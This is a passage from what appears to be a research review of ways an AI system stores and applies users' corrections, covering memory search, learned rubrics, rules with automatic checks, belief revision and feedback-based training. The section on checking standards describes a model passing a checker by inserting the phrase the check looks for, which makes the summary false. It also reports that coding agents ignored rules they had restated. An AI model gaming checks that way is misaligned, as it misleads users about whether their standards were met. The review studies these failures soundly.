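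*Keep It InMind* (2026) attributes such failures to the search choosing which notes to include before the language model sees them. The model might recognize how a note bears on a request, but only if the search has included that note. For example, a capable model can recognize that the size of a study depends on how the team will judge the result, but the search chooses notes without using that knowledge.

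Madaan and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tested MemPrompt on moral judgements. Filling in a false time sheet and telling your parents you are studying when you are at a party are very different situations, but both involve lying to authority. The researchers trained a model to predict the user's comment on a new situation, then searched the stored comments for the one closest to the prediction. This scored 45.2%, compared with 38.5% for an ordinary search and 34.4% for GPT-3 without a memory. The method suits objections that many people share, such as moral rules, but for an unusual standard the system would have to predict much of what it is meant to learn.

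A system could instead accept weaker matches, but this would let more memories from unrelated areas of the user's life into the prompt. *PersistBench* (2026) varied how similar a memory had to be to enter the prompt. A stricter threshold kept out more of these unrelated memories, but the model then failed more often on tasks where a memory would have helped.

According to *PersistBench*, the most widely used assistants with memory put every memory into every prompt rather than searching for relevant ones. This seems the better default for one person's standards, because a user may have only a dozen. The prompt then contains both the standards and the request, so the model can use its background knowledge to connect them. It must still determine which standards apply, so a note is safer if it includes the conditions under which it applies. Zhou and colleagues treat corrections as rules that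 later feedback can revise, not only as memories to retrieve.

### From comments to principles

A comment is easier to reuse if it no longer refers to the response that prompted it. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, Gallego (2026) has the model generalize each comment before saving it. For example, a complaint that the second paragraph lacks synesthetic language (language that mixes the senses) becomes a principle about describing "colors that sound". The model keeps these principles in text files. Before a new task, it reads the file names and opens the files that look relevant.

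In a sequence of 12 writing tasks of mixed types, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 with this memory and 0.52 without feedback. An LLM judge with a hidden rubric wrote the comments and gave the scores, so each comment reflected a general rule that the model could find. Gallego also instructs the model to aim for generalization rather than concrete examples. This works when the same rubric applies to every task of one type, but a real user may have meant a comment to apply only to one document.

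Choosing files by name lets the model use its own knowledge in the search, but it has to choose before reading the files. If it had saved the statistician's standard in "trial_summaries.txt", it would be unlikely to open that file for a question about recruitment.

*ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) involves the user in generalizing from feedback. It shows three possible responses at each turn of a conversation, and the user can praise, criticise or rewrite any of them. When the user praises or criticises a response, a model suggests three reasons, and the user picks one or writes another. The model turns the reason into a principle and adds it to the chatbot's instructions. When the user rewrites a response, the model compares the two versions and derives a principle from the differences. Users can edit all the principles.

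Fourteen professionals used the tool to improve chatbots that plan holidays or meals. They produced an average of 6.8 principles per chatbot, compared with 4.4 when they had to write the principles without this help, and they found the work easier. The reasons behind the principles differed between praise and criticism:

| Source of the principle | Principles | Reason suggested by the model | Reason written by the user |
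|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 40 | 37 | 3 |
| Criticism | 28 | 8 | 20 |

(The other 27 principles came from rewrites or were entirely the participants' own.)

The model's suggestions may have been better for praise, or people may care less about why they like something. Suggestions can also lead people to accept a reason that isn't the real one, a problem similar to choice blindness. This may have happened to one participant, who disliked an answer about pizzerias without knowing why and chose a suggestion that was "at least one of many potential reasons".

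Principles generalized from feedback often had the wrong scope. One participant praised the holiday chatbot for asking about the budget before it recommended a destination. The resulting principle was to ask about the budget, and the chatbot then stopped asking about anything else. Another participant, writing principles without the tool's help, wanted at least ten recommendations when looking for hotels and later wanted exactly one when choosing between them. The participant saved both principles without specifying when each applied, and the chatbot alternated between them. Petridis and colleagues asked participants to act as designers of a chatbot for other people and measured how they felt about the principles, so the study is better evidence about how people write principles than about how well a chatbot learns what they want.

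### Learning a rubric from a reviewer's comments

ConstitutionMaker derives each principle from one reaction. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the company Sakana AI, looks for the criteria behind many comments from the same reviewer. The data are documents in which the reviewer has highlighted passages and commented on each one. The researchers use 60% of the documents to learn a rubric, 20% to choose between versions of it, and 20% for the final test.

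Each criterion in the rubric has at least four elements:

- *Conditions* for when to comment.
- *The concern* to raise, and how specific to be about it.
- *Boundaries* that separate the criterion from similar ones.
- *Examples* of passages with the reviewer's comments on them.

One criterion, learned from reviews of proposals for bachelor's theses, covers factual claims that lack a citation. It excludes general introductory statements and sentences that are merely unclear, and its examples include the comment "Citation needed!" The criterion's scope, exclusions and examples resemble the fields of an error record. The main difference is that the system infers the conditions and boundaries from many comments instead of guessing them from one.

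The method then tests and revises the rubric:

1. A model reads all the training comments and writes an initial rubric.
2. Given a document, a highlighted passage and the rubric, the model predicts the reviewer's comment and lists the criteria it used.
3. An LLM judge compares the prediction with the real comment. It gives a score from 0 to 10 for whether they raise the same concern at the same level of detail, and explains the score.
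4. Another model call revises the rubric. It can add a missing criterion, split or narrow one that is too broad, clarify a boundary, or merge duplicates.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 for ten rounds and keeps the version that best predicts the comments in the second group of documents.

For each comment, the model that revises the rubric receives a bundle

h = (q, y, ŷ, s, e, C)

where q is the passage, y the reviewer's comment, ŷ the predicted comment, s the score, e the judge's explanation and C the set of criteria used. The bundle lets the model trace a bad prediction to the criterion that caused it. If it receives the same information as separate lists, it can't easily tell which criterion led to which mistake.

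Yoshida and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks. The table's retrieval column gives the results when the model saw the three most similar past comments instead of a rubric.

| Task | Comments | No rubric | Retrieval | Initial rubric | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | Real | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Essays | Real | 7.98 | 8.39 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Medical chats | Synthesized | 6.62 | 7.08 | 6.72 | 7.31 |
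| Biology | Synthesized | 0.56 | 2.30 | 2.66 | 2.75 |
| Chemistry | Synthesized | 1.76 | 3.12 | 3.42 | 3.73 |
| Cybersecurity | Synthesized | 1.18 | 4.76 | 7.13 | 7.43 |
| Education | Synthesized | 1.37 | 2.26 | 3.96 | 3.95 |
| Health | Synthesized | 1.82 | 2.75 | 3.84 | 4.75 |
| Materials science | Synthesized | 1.79 | 2.06 | 2.43 | 2.31 |
| **Average** | | **2.90** | **3.97** | **4.66** | **4.93** |

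The initial rubric accounts for 1.76 of the 2.03 points of improvement. Ten rounds of revision added the other 0.27, about half of which came from using bundles instead of separate lists. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from a single summary of the comments. Similarly, *FLEx* found that explanations of benchmark errors were more useful after a model had condensed them.

The average gain combines very different results for real and synthesized comments. On the two tasks with real comments, the full method gained about 0.6 points over having no rubric, compared with 2.4 points on the other seven. For those seven, a model wrote the documents and then the comments from an existing rubric, which gives an advantage to a method that looks for a rubric. Real reviewers may be less consistent, and may comment on things that no general criterion covers.

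Only the research proposal task tested one real person's standards, because Yoshida and colleagues limited it to a single reviewer. It had the smallest gain of the nine (0.42 points), less than the standard deviation between runs without a rubric (0.57). The reviewer had commented on 12 proposals, and three of those formed the final test. The essay comments don't identify who wrote them, and the model predicted them well without a rubric, so there was little room to improve.

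One failed prediction suggests why this reviewer was hard to imitate. A student had written that the need for computing power could limit a model's use in hospitals. The reviewer objected that training on the large datasets takes this power but deployment does not, while the predicted comment praised the student for mentioning the problem. The reviewer was relying on knowledge of the subject rather than a standard that would apply to the next proposal, so even a rubric that perfectly described what the reviewer wanted from a proposal would not have predicted the objection.

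Because the rubric is text, a person can also find mistakes in it. After all the revisions, one example under the citation criterion was still a comment that the student had drifted from the proposal's topic, which has nothing to do with citations. The reviewer could delete it in a few seconds, and might also remove criteria they no longer hold, since a rubric built from old comments doesn't reflect criteria drift.

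For the six specialist subjects, from biology to materials science, Yoshida and colleagues could compare the learned rubrics with the original rubrics used to synthesize the comments. An LLM judge scored how much of the original rubric the learned one covered. Revision raised this coverage score from 8.07 to 9.24 out of 10, but a separate score for avoiding unnecessary criteria fell from 7.99 to 7.80. The rubrics also helped a model edit weak drafts. After three rounds, the drafts met 3.41 more of the original criteria without a rubric, 4.03 more with the initial rubric and 4.30 more with the revised one.

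In all of these tests, the system receives a passage that the reviewer chose to comment on, so it never has to decide whether a comment is needed. A rubric that found fault with every sentence would lose no points for doing so. The tests therefore don't show whether the system overgeneralizes the standards of someone who makes exceptions, such as the statistician. A better test would include passages that the reviewer read and left alone, although silence is only weak evidence of approval.

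The method also needs many comments. The reviewer of the research proposals supplied 118 for training, and few chatbot users will explain that many errors. The method is better suited to supervisors, editors and teachers, who already write comments as part of their work.

### When the model writes the explanation

People who won't explain errors may still have examples of what they want. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, used texts that a person had already written. The model sees some of these texts and attempts the task that another was written for. It compares its attempt with the person's version and explains how the styles differ. If the attempt isn't close enough, the system adds the attempt and the explanation to the prompt as an example of what to avoid. It goes through the texts four times and keeps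 the prompt that does best on two texts it had set aside.

The researchers tested this on 10 students and 10 journalists, with seven texts by each author for learning. An LLM judge decided which of two new texts was closer in style to the author's other writing. For the students, Claude 3 Sonnet's imitation beat the author's own text in 54.5% of comparisons. This fell to 46.0% without the explanations, and to 43.5% without the explanations or the failed attempts. The explanations accounted for 8.5 of the 11 points gained over showing the model only the author's texts.

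The gain was in style only, and the measure of style is doubtful. An imitation can't be more like the author than the author is, so a figure above 50% suggests the judge rewarded exaggerated versions of certain habits. The researchers also selected the authors whom the judge could identify most reliably, so the method may do worse for people with a less distinctive style.

The finished prompts worked badly with other models. When Claude 3 Sonnet used the prompt developed for GPT-4o, its win rate against the students fell from 54.5% to 42.5%. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the prompt's failed attempts and explanations, which described GPT-4o's mistakes rather than Claude's. A developer who switches models might therefore have to rebuild every user's prompt. The statistician's sentence, "we must analyse everyone randomised", should be easier to transfer because it describes the team's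 needs rather than one model's mistakes, but the study didn't test statements like this.

*Unlearning Misalignment for Personalized LLM Adaptation via Instance-Response-Dependent Discrepancies* (Chen, Nitanda and Tsang, 2025) proposes a related method, Consistent Marginalization. It compares the model's responses with a few examples of what the user prefers and stores the discrepancies in a personal memory bank. Each discrepancy depends on both the request and the response, so the memory can reflect that a user wants different things in different situations. The paper reports better alignment across several fields and models. As in the previous method, the user supplies examples but doesn't have to explain them.

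A model that writes the explanation can only describe differences that are visible in the text. This is often enough for style, because most of what makes an email sound like its author is on the page. But suppose the model compares its trial summary with one that the statistician's team wrote. The team's version reports a probability, is two sentences shorter and contains slightly different numbers. The model might write that the statistician likes short summaries. Nothing in either text shows that the length was accidental, or that the numbers changed because the team must include every patient. The word "must", which marked this standard as binding, would also be missing. And the team would first have to write a good summary itself, which is the work it wanted the model to do.

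The user's own explanation has less of an advantage for matters of taste, because people often misjudge what influenced them, while their writing shows what they actually do. A model that detects a student's rhetorical questions may describe that student's style better than the student could. For constraints and most goals, the system still needs the user's reason or a document that contains it. It could suggest a reason and let the user correct it, as ConstitutionMaker does, but it should also let the user give a different one. Petridis and colleagues' participants could choose from three suggested criticisms each time, but they wrote their own for 20 of the 28 principles that came from criticism.

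## Rules with a stated scope and an automatic check

A model can have the right note in its prompt and still not act on it, as FLARE's answers showed. Zhou and colleagues call this the access–compliance gap. Their system, TellOnce, tries to close it by turning each correction into a rule with a stated scope and, where possible, a check that runs while the model works.

### Having a rule and following it

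The researchers measured the gap using 32 transcripts from about two months of one real user's work with coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs. In these transcripts, the user corrected the agents 142 times. The researchers turned 19 of these corrections, all recurring complaints, into test tasks and removed the user's preference from each request. They then wrote 29 checks of whether the finished work respected the preferences, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files. The other 123 corrections supplied the rules and memories.

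Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions.

| What the model received | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a general-purpose memory system | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task, as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with a stated scope and criteria, plus a checker | 70.1% |

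Picking out the relevant rules made no difference, probably because a model can easily read 29 rules at once. The models had the information but didn't use it. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it, while others treated a rule as less important than finishing the task. The models did much better with the checker, but that condition also spelled out what would count as compliance, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the checking. Even with both, the models failed nearly a third of the checks.

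This evidence is unusually direct because a real person made the corrections during real work. But it comes from only one person, whose preferences concerned tidiness, workflow and style in programming. The percentages could be very different for someone whose complaints resemble the statistician's.

### From a correction to a check

TellOnce processes a correction in six steps.

1. *Detect.* A model reads the user's message alone and flags anything that might be a correction. If in doubt, it flags the message.
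2. *Interpret.* The model reads the recent conversation to work out what the user rejects and what they still accept. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" produces no lasting rule. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" produces one immediately, so the user doesn't have to complain twice.
3. *Reconcile.* The system compares the requirement with its existing rules, and can reuse, revise or replace one of them or add another. It attaches an exception to the rule that the exception modifies. It removes a requirement only if the user has explicitly withdrawn it.
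4. *Compile.* A simple rule without conditions, such as a word limit, gets an ordinary program as its check. If a rule needs interpretation, a language model does the checking. A clear rule that the system can't check reliably stays in the prompt as guidance, and an ambiguous one stays inactive, so the agent never sees it.
5. *Validate.* The system writes three to nine examples of work that follows the rule, breaks it or falls outside its scope. A separate model call labels them without seeing the intended labels. The check goes into use only if the two sets of labels agree and the check gets every example right.
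6. *Intervene.* In later tasks, the system selects the rules that apply and checks the agent's planned actions, files and draft reply. It can block an action or ask for a revision, up to three times per request. The agent can appeal against a judgement if it has evidence, and the user's current instructions take precedence over stored rules.

Suppose a programmer says, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." The check must compare the edited file with the earlier version. If the workaround is still there but the comment explaining it is gone, the agent has broken the rule. A reworded explanation passes. If the earlier version is unavailable, the check must return "unknown", which the system doesn't count as compliance.

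Checking the statistician's rule about patients would require similar evidence. A check could compare the number of patients analysed with the number randomised. If the summary gives neither number and the checker has no access to the calculation, it should again return "unknown".

### Results with simulated users

Zhou and colleagues tested the whole system on two benchmarks, ClawArena and the travel-planning part of MemoryArena. In ClawArena, agents answer questions about a set of files that changes as they work. Three simulated users corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze what each system had stored and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections.

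The table shows the percentage of responses that broke at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem was the best of the rival memory systems. The next two columns show the results of using TellOnce's own rules as text, without the checks.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | PGMem | All rules as text | Selected rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
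| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

In five of the six rows, most of the improvement over no memory came from putting well-written rules in the prompt. Checking removed another 15 to 16 points on ClawArena, close to the 16-point difference in the diagnostic, but less than 3 points on travel planning. The final check before delivery contributed at most about 5 points, so the system seems to gain more from catching problems while the agent is working. The agents' task scores hardly changed.

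There were only three simulated users, and results varied widely among them. With GPT-5.6 Luna on ClawArena, selected rules averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 16 points across users. A single model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, wrote the rules, ran the checks and graded the results. Its checks and grades will probably agree on borderline cases, which may make the checks look more useful than a person would find them.

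The simulation was also compared with the correction histories of five real researchers. It was good at predicting when a researcher would complain, with an F1 of 0.906 out of 1. But when the researcher had complained, the simulated complaint expressed the same preference only 67% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that TellOnce can carry a correction into later tasks than that it learns what real people want.

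Tests of TellOnce's individual steps show where it loses or distorts rules. Given 192 instructions, it faithfully captured 105 of the 120 that should have become lasting rules. It rightly stored none of the 48 that applied to only one task, and none of the 24 that left unclear when they should apply. For 16 corrections from real logs, it chose the right kind of update 15 times, and in 13 of those it also picked the right existing rule. The mistakes mostly occurred when several rules were about related things.

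The system also misses a larger share of the applicable rules when the list is long. With 47 stored rules, it selected 93.3% of those that applied to a task, and with 497 it selected 80.0%. One person is unlikely to need 500 rules, but a team that pools its corrections might.

### Corrections compiled into clinical programs

A system can also compile corrections into programs that produce the answer. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes FD-SCoPE, which answers questions about a table of 159 cancer-trial records. Many of the answers, such as which platinum drug a treatment contains, aren't stored in the table, so the system has to derive them from other fields.

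When an expert corrects such values, FD-SCoPE groups the corrections by question type and has a model write a short program that reproduces them. If there are at least six distinct values, the system withholds 30% of them from the model. It accepts the program only if the program gets at least 90% of the values the model saw and at least 90% of the withheld ones right.

Corrections to 299 questions yielded 24 programs, and F1 on 1,201 held-out questions rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. The improvement was concentrated in a few of the 31 question types. F1 for dosing schedules rose from 21% to 93%, while F1 for 20 types changed by less than a point. The programs also generalised across trials, since accuracy on half of the trials rose from 84.1% to 90.5% when the researchers took corrections only from the other half.

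The researchers simulated these corrections by supplying the reference answers instead of collecting corrections from clinicians, so every correction was right and consistent with the others. Most of the answers were facts about drugs and trials rather than anyone's personal standards. The closest thing to a personal standard was a convention such as how to group follow-up times into bands, which another team might do differently. The results show that a system can reuse reliable corrections, but not how well it would handle a real expert's complaints.

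F1 fell from 100% to 5.9% on one type of question, the 17 about anti-VEGF drugs (which act on the growth of blood vessels), because the system reused a program meant for a neighbouring type. The acceptance test had shown that the program worked on its own type of question, but hadn't tested where it should stop applying. TellOnce's validation includes examples outside the rule's scope, which could catch this mistake if one of them came from the neighbouring type. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert should approve every learned rule.

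### Repairing a rule that covers too much

When a rule gives the wrong result in a new case, the simplest repair is to keep the rule and add an exception. Ripple-down rules, a method from the early 1990s, work this way. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) illustrates the method with a simulated rescue worker that starts with the rule "do nothing". A trainer sees that someone is buried and adds an exception so that the worker digs the person out. If no rule covers a case, the trainer adds an "else" clause.

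Experts have maintained such rules for years in real workplaces. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a trainee pathologist at a Sydney hospital built about 2,000 rules that added comments to laboratory results. In a later commercial version, pathologists typically need a minute or two to add a rule. One collection that grew to 3,000 rules took about 28 hours of work in its first year and 10 hours or less in later years. (The account discloses that Paul Compton, who worked on the method from the start, owns a small share of the company.)

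This is encouraging evidence that experts will turn their reasons into rules if it takes little effort. The pathologists were quick because they had already noticed what was unusual about a case and only had to select that feature on a screen. A laboratory report has a fixed list of measurements to select from, but a user complaining about an essay or a trial summary has no such list.

A paper in the *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* argues that nobody can fully define the circumstances in which a piece of knowledge applies, so every fix will eventually need another. Users' standards also change, which is known as criteria drift and is a second reason to expect further fixes.

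Language models can now write the exceptions to a rule. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EXTC, a system that learns a rulebook from labelled examples. If a rule fires wrongly, one model proposes exceptions based on those cases and another rewrites the rule. If no rule fires when one should, the system writes a new one. One of its rules predicts hospital readmission for cancer patients discharged while their disease is unstable or under intensive treatment, except for stable patients who haven't started treatment and have no new complications. EXTC needs many labelled cases to find such an exception, whereas a user's explanation might state it directly.

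EXTC also avoids "else" clauses. Each rule contains its own conditions, so a person can read or change one without tracing the rules before it. This would suit a user who wants to inspect what a system has stored about them.

Exceptions can have their own exceptions, and language models sometimes misjudge cases under such rules. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 misjudged 7 of 68 cases under an invented law on spacecraft. It was wrong again in all ten further attempts at each of the seven. A prompt that explained the difficulty reduced these mistakes to four but caused 20 new ones in the other direction.

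By April most of the original failures had disappeared, although the model's name hadn't changed. Simpson and colleagues sell a rule engine as an alternative to such models, so they benefit from reporting failures. Newer models may also handle these rules better. But the episode shows that an LLM-based check can start behaving differently without anyone editing the rule. A system could catch such changes by keeping each check's validation examples and rerunning them whenever the model changes.

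### Testing a repair before keeping it

A repair can break something that used to work, so *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) tests each change before accepting it. The system was developed for tasks such as finding names and dates in court decisions. A language model writes the rules as patterns of characters and proposes patches when they fail. The system keeps a patch only if, on documents the model didn't see when writing it, overall F1 doesn't fall or precision improves.

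For information with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, the first set of rules had an F1 of 74.2. Patching the rules without this test lowered F1 to 63.2, because the patches fitted the particular failures the model had seen. Patching with the test raised F1 to 83.5.

The researchers then wrote one sentence of feedback on each of three faulty rules. The rule for quantities was matching case numbers such as 1432/03, so the researchers told the system never to match that pattern. F1 for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6. The other two types that received feedback gained 3.4 and 0.6 points, while demographic details, which received none, lost 2.7. These smaller changes mean little, because results can vary by about 3 points between runs. A single sentence can therefore repair a rule, at least when the person writing it has inspected the rule and knows what is wrong with it, but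 few chatbot users would do that.

A user's past reactions could serve as the labelled test set that their standards otherwise lack. After a repair, the rules should still flag the responses the user complained about, unless the user has since changed their mind, and should not flag those the user explicitly accepted. Even ten saved responses might reveal that a new exception has disabled an old rule.

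RuleChef's pruning would be riskier for an individual. It drops any rule whose removal doesn't lower the score on the test documents. If the statistician's team needs a binding rule only twice a year, the rule might not affect any of the saved responses, and the system would delete it.

### When a new rule contradicts an old one

If two of RuleChef's rules disagree, the one with the higher priority wins, and precision on the test documents breaks ties. The system discounts small samples, so a rule that was right 2 times out of 2 doesn't beat one that was right 95 times out of 100. At the usual 95% confidence level, the first record supports a precision of at least 34%, and the second at least 89%. Relying on past precision makes sense when both rules predict a fact. But a user's latest instruction has no record, and it may be right simply because the user has changed their mind.

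Belief revision, a branch of logic, offers a better starting point. Its usual principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) puts it, is to give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. The theory grew partly out of studies of changing legal codes, so applying it to rules is reasonable. In the standard model, K is everything a person currently accepts and p is a new sentence:

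K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here ¬p means "not p", ÷ means removing a sentence and + means adding one. The person first removes just enough from K that it no longer contradicts p, then adds p.

Suppose a system has stored three rules for the statistician's trial:

- *A.* Every analysis includes everyone randomised.
- *B.* Every summary gives the probability that the benefit exceeds the threshold.
- *C.* Every analysis uses a prior.

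The statistician then writes, "From now on, also give a per-protocol result." This new rule, D, contradicts A because a per-protocol result leaves out some patients. D doesn't conflict with B or C, so they should stay as they are. The system can deal with A in several ways.

| Change | Effect on the main analysis | Effect on other analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A unchanged and add D | Must include everyone | The per-protocol result is both required and forbidden |
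| Delete A and add D | May leave patients out | May leave patients out |
| Limit A to the main analysis and add D | Must include everyone | Any of them may leave patients out |
| Give A an exception for per-protocol results and add D | Must include everyone | Only the per-protocol result may leave patients out |

The last option changes the least. Rule A would become "Every analysis includes everyone randomised, except a clearly labelled per-protocol result that accompanies the main one." The statistician's "also" supports the condition that the per-protocol result must accompany the main one. If the statistician had written "this time" instead of "from now on", the system should have written the per-protocol result and left Rule A unchanged.

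Whether the formula leads to this result depends on how the system stores its rules. The standard model assumes that K contains all of its own consequences. Rule A implies that the main analysis includes everyone, so K also contains that requirement and can keep it after the system deletes A. A computer can store only a finite list, which *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) calls a belief base. If the list contains A but not its consequences, deleting A also removes the requirement that the main analysis include everyone. A system that keeps a list should therefore narrow a rule where it can, and delete it only if nothing in it still applies.

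The theory is less helpful when the system has to choose which of two old rules to give up. Under the theory, it should give up the less "entrenched" belief, the one with less value for later reasoning, but Almeida and Casals note that the theory provides little guidance on how to rank beliefs this way. The system could rank a user's standards by the strictness field in their error records. The statistician said "must" about the patients, so the system should confirm any exception to that rule, but it could shorten or lengthen its summaries without asking.

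The standard model also always accepts the new sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the model's most controversial assumption about revision. If the statistician hurriedly wrote "just drop the patients who stopped", a system that followed the model would abandon a requirement that the statistician may have no authority to waive.

### Retiring rules

Some rules stop being useful without anything contradicting them. In *Tuning the Stochastic Machine*, Andrikopoulos (2026) argues that tools for saving corrections already exist, but teams lack a discipline for managing what they save. Every stored rule takes up room in the prompt and competes with the others for the model's attention. Andrikopoulos, a systems engineer, bases the advice on three cases from personal practice. The advice is well explained, but the paper reports no measurements of how much it helps.

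The first recommendation is to record each rule's date, the incident that prompted it and the reason for it. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether the rule still matters. The rule "Use a sceptical prior", for example, might be a lasting policy or a response to one reviewer's objection. If an error comes back despite a rule, Andrikopoulos advises strengthening that rule instead of adding a second one.

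Usage counts are a poor guide to which rules to retire. A rule that works perfectly prevents the error and leaves no trace, so it can look useless, which Andrikopoulos calls the deterrence paradox. A team can instead count how often the risky situation arises. The rules for the statistician's trial can be retired once the trial has finished and nobody asks about it. But if requests for summaries still arrive every week, a lack of complaints about missing patients may mean that the rule is working. The team could also give the model tasks designed to provoke the error, with and without the rule.

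Andrikopoulos would turn a written rule into an automatic check where possible, because a check leaves a record when it blocks something. Retired rules go into an archive and can be restored if the error recurs.

If the statistician withdraws rule A and restores it a month later, it is unclear whether the per-protocol exception should come back too. Logicians disagree about a similar principle, called recovery, under which removing a belief and adding it back restores everything lost with it. In one counterexample, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel. If they later learn from a reliable source that she had a child, they still have no reason to believe again that she had a son and a daughter. With the archived version and its history, a system could show the statistician the exception and ask whether to restore it.

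Controls can also cause the harm they were meant to prevent. In one of Andrikopoulos's cases, an AI assistant recommended a way of reading files that was meant to avoid disturbing certain processor cores but disturbed them. In another, a review found two faults in a list of permitted network addresses before anyone used it. One was a formatting error that would have stopped the list from blocking anything. The other was an incomplete address range, 192.168.1.0/ instead of 192.168.1.0/24, which the software treated as permission for every address. Andrikopoulos now asks, for every control, what configuration would make it cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

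### Standards that resist checking

Suppose a system checks a user's rule about patients by searching for the words "all randomised patients". A summary based only on patients who completed the trial fails the check, so the system asks the model to revise it. The easiest revision is to add the missing words. The summary then passes, but it now contains a false statement that wasn't in the original.

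TellOnce tries to prevent this by forbidding its compiler to simplify a requirement just to make it easier to verify. As a result, many rules get no check. In a test with 31 clearly stated rules, the system correctly declined to check 19 because it couldn't reliably judge them from what it could observe. Of the other 12, eight got a check that passed all its examples. The 23 rules without such a check could at best remain as text in the prompt, where the model might ignore them. In a separate test on six rules, a language model carried out the checks and judged 45 of 48 pieces of work correctly.

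Some standards are hard to check only because the checker lacks evidence. For example, it might be able to check the calculation behind a p-value if it had access to the analysis code. Other standards are hard to check because they depend on meaning. RuleChef's best F1 was 83.5 for formatted information, but 47.8 for people, organisations and other types defined by meaning. A language model can often judge standards that depend on meaning, but it may misread them. Checking whether a goal was met can be harder still, because it may become clear only after the meeting whether a summary helped the team decide. For a complaint such as "the flow is not natural", the user may be the only reliable judge.

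Replacing such a standard with something a program can measure can defeat its purpose. "Keep it short" is presumably meant to save the reader's time. If it becomes "use fewer than 200 words", a padded 190-word answer to a yes-or-no question would pass, and a 250-word list of drug interactions would fail even if the patient needed every item. The system would also record perfect compliance while the user was still annoyed, so nobody would have a reason to revisit the rule.

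A partial check can be useful if the system doesn't treat a pass as proof. If a summary's main analysis includes fewer patients than the trial randomised, the summary has broken the statistician's rule. If the numbers match, the analysis might still have handled missing outcomes in a way the team wouldn't accept, so the check should return "unknown". The full rule would stay in the prompt, and the check would catch only clear violations.

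## Training the model on explanations

A developer can also use explanations to change the model's weights. The model could then follow a user's standard without a note in its prompt or a check on its output. It might also learn standards that are hard to write as rules, such as what one reader means by "natural" flow. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* describes training methods that range from keeping the whole critique as an input to reducing it to a single number.

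### Imitation learning from language feedback

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, proposed an early method with three steps:

1. A person writes feedback on a response, and a model uses it to write several revisions.
2. The system selects the revision that seems to use the feedback best.
3. The system fine-tunes a model, which means training it further, to produce that revision from the original request alone.

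The researchers wrote feedback on 100 summaries of Reddit posts. A version of GPT-3 produced 20 revisions of each summary, and the system chose the one whose embedding was closest to that of the feedback. Evaluators preferred summaries from a model fine-tuned on the chosen revisions to Reddit users' summaries of their own posts in 51% of comparisons. A model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries reached 44%. With only 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

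In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 5,000 posts and named the method imitation learning from language feedback. This time crowdworkers described the most important shortcoming of each summary. Their feedback was more varied, and choosing revisions by embedding no longer beat choosing at random. The researchers instead asked a language model whether each revision incorporated the feedback.

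The crowdworkers also wrote their own summaries, which were much better than the Reddit users'. The model trained on revisions beat these summaries in 31.3% of comparisons, compared with 28.9% for the model trained on the crowdworkers' summaries and 27.3% for the one trained on unrevised summaries. When the researchers added a reward model trained on pairwise preferences and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries, the win rate rose to 50.8%. The written feedback and the preferences therefore seem to have supplied partly different information.

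Many of the revisions failed to address the feedback. In a separate check, the selected revisions fixed the most important shortcoming 57% of the time, compared with 31% for revisions written without any feedback. Newer models would probably write better revisions, but this method will always train the model on any mistakes the revisions contain.

The method also discards the explanation before training starts, so the training example wouldn't show which of the statistician's standards must be met. The researchers pooled feedback from many crowdworkers, so their results show that a model can learn what makes a summary better for most readers, but not whether it can learn what one reader requires.

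### Self-distillation from user interactions

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) presents a method based on the fact that a model can often identify what was wrong with its answer after reading the user's reply. The method trains the model to answer as though it had read that reply in advance. The researchers call this self-distillation because the same model is both teacher and student. It needs no revisions, ratings or separate reward model.

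The data are triples (x, y, o). Here x is the conversation up to and including the user's latest request, y is the model's response, and o is the user's next message. For each triple, the system does the following:

1. It records how probable each token of y was when the model wrote it. These probabilities come from the model's ordinary policy, π(· | x).
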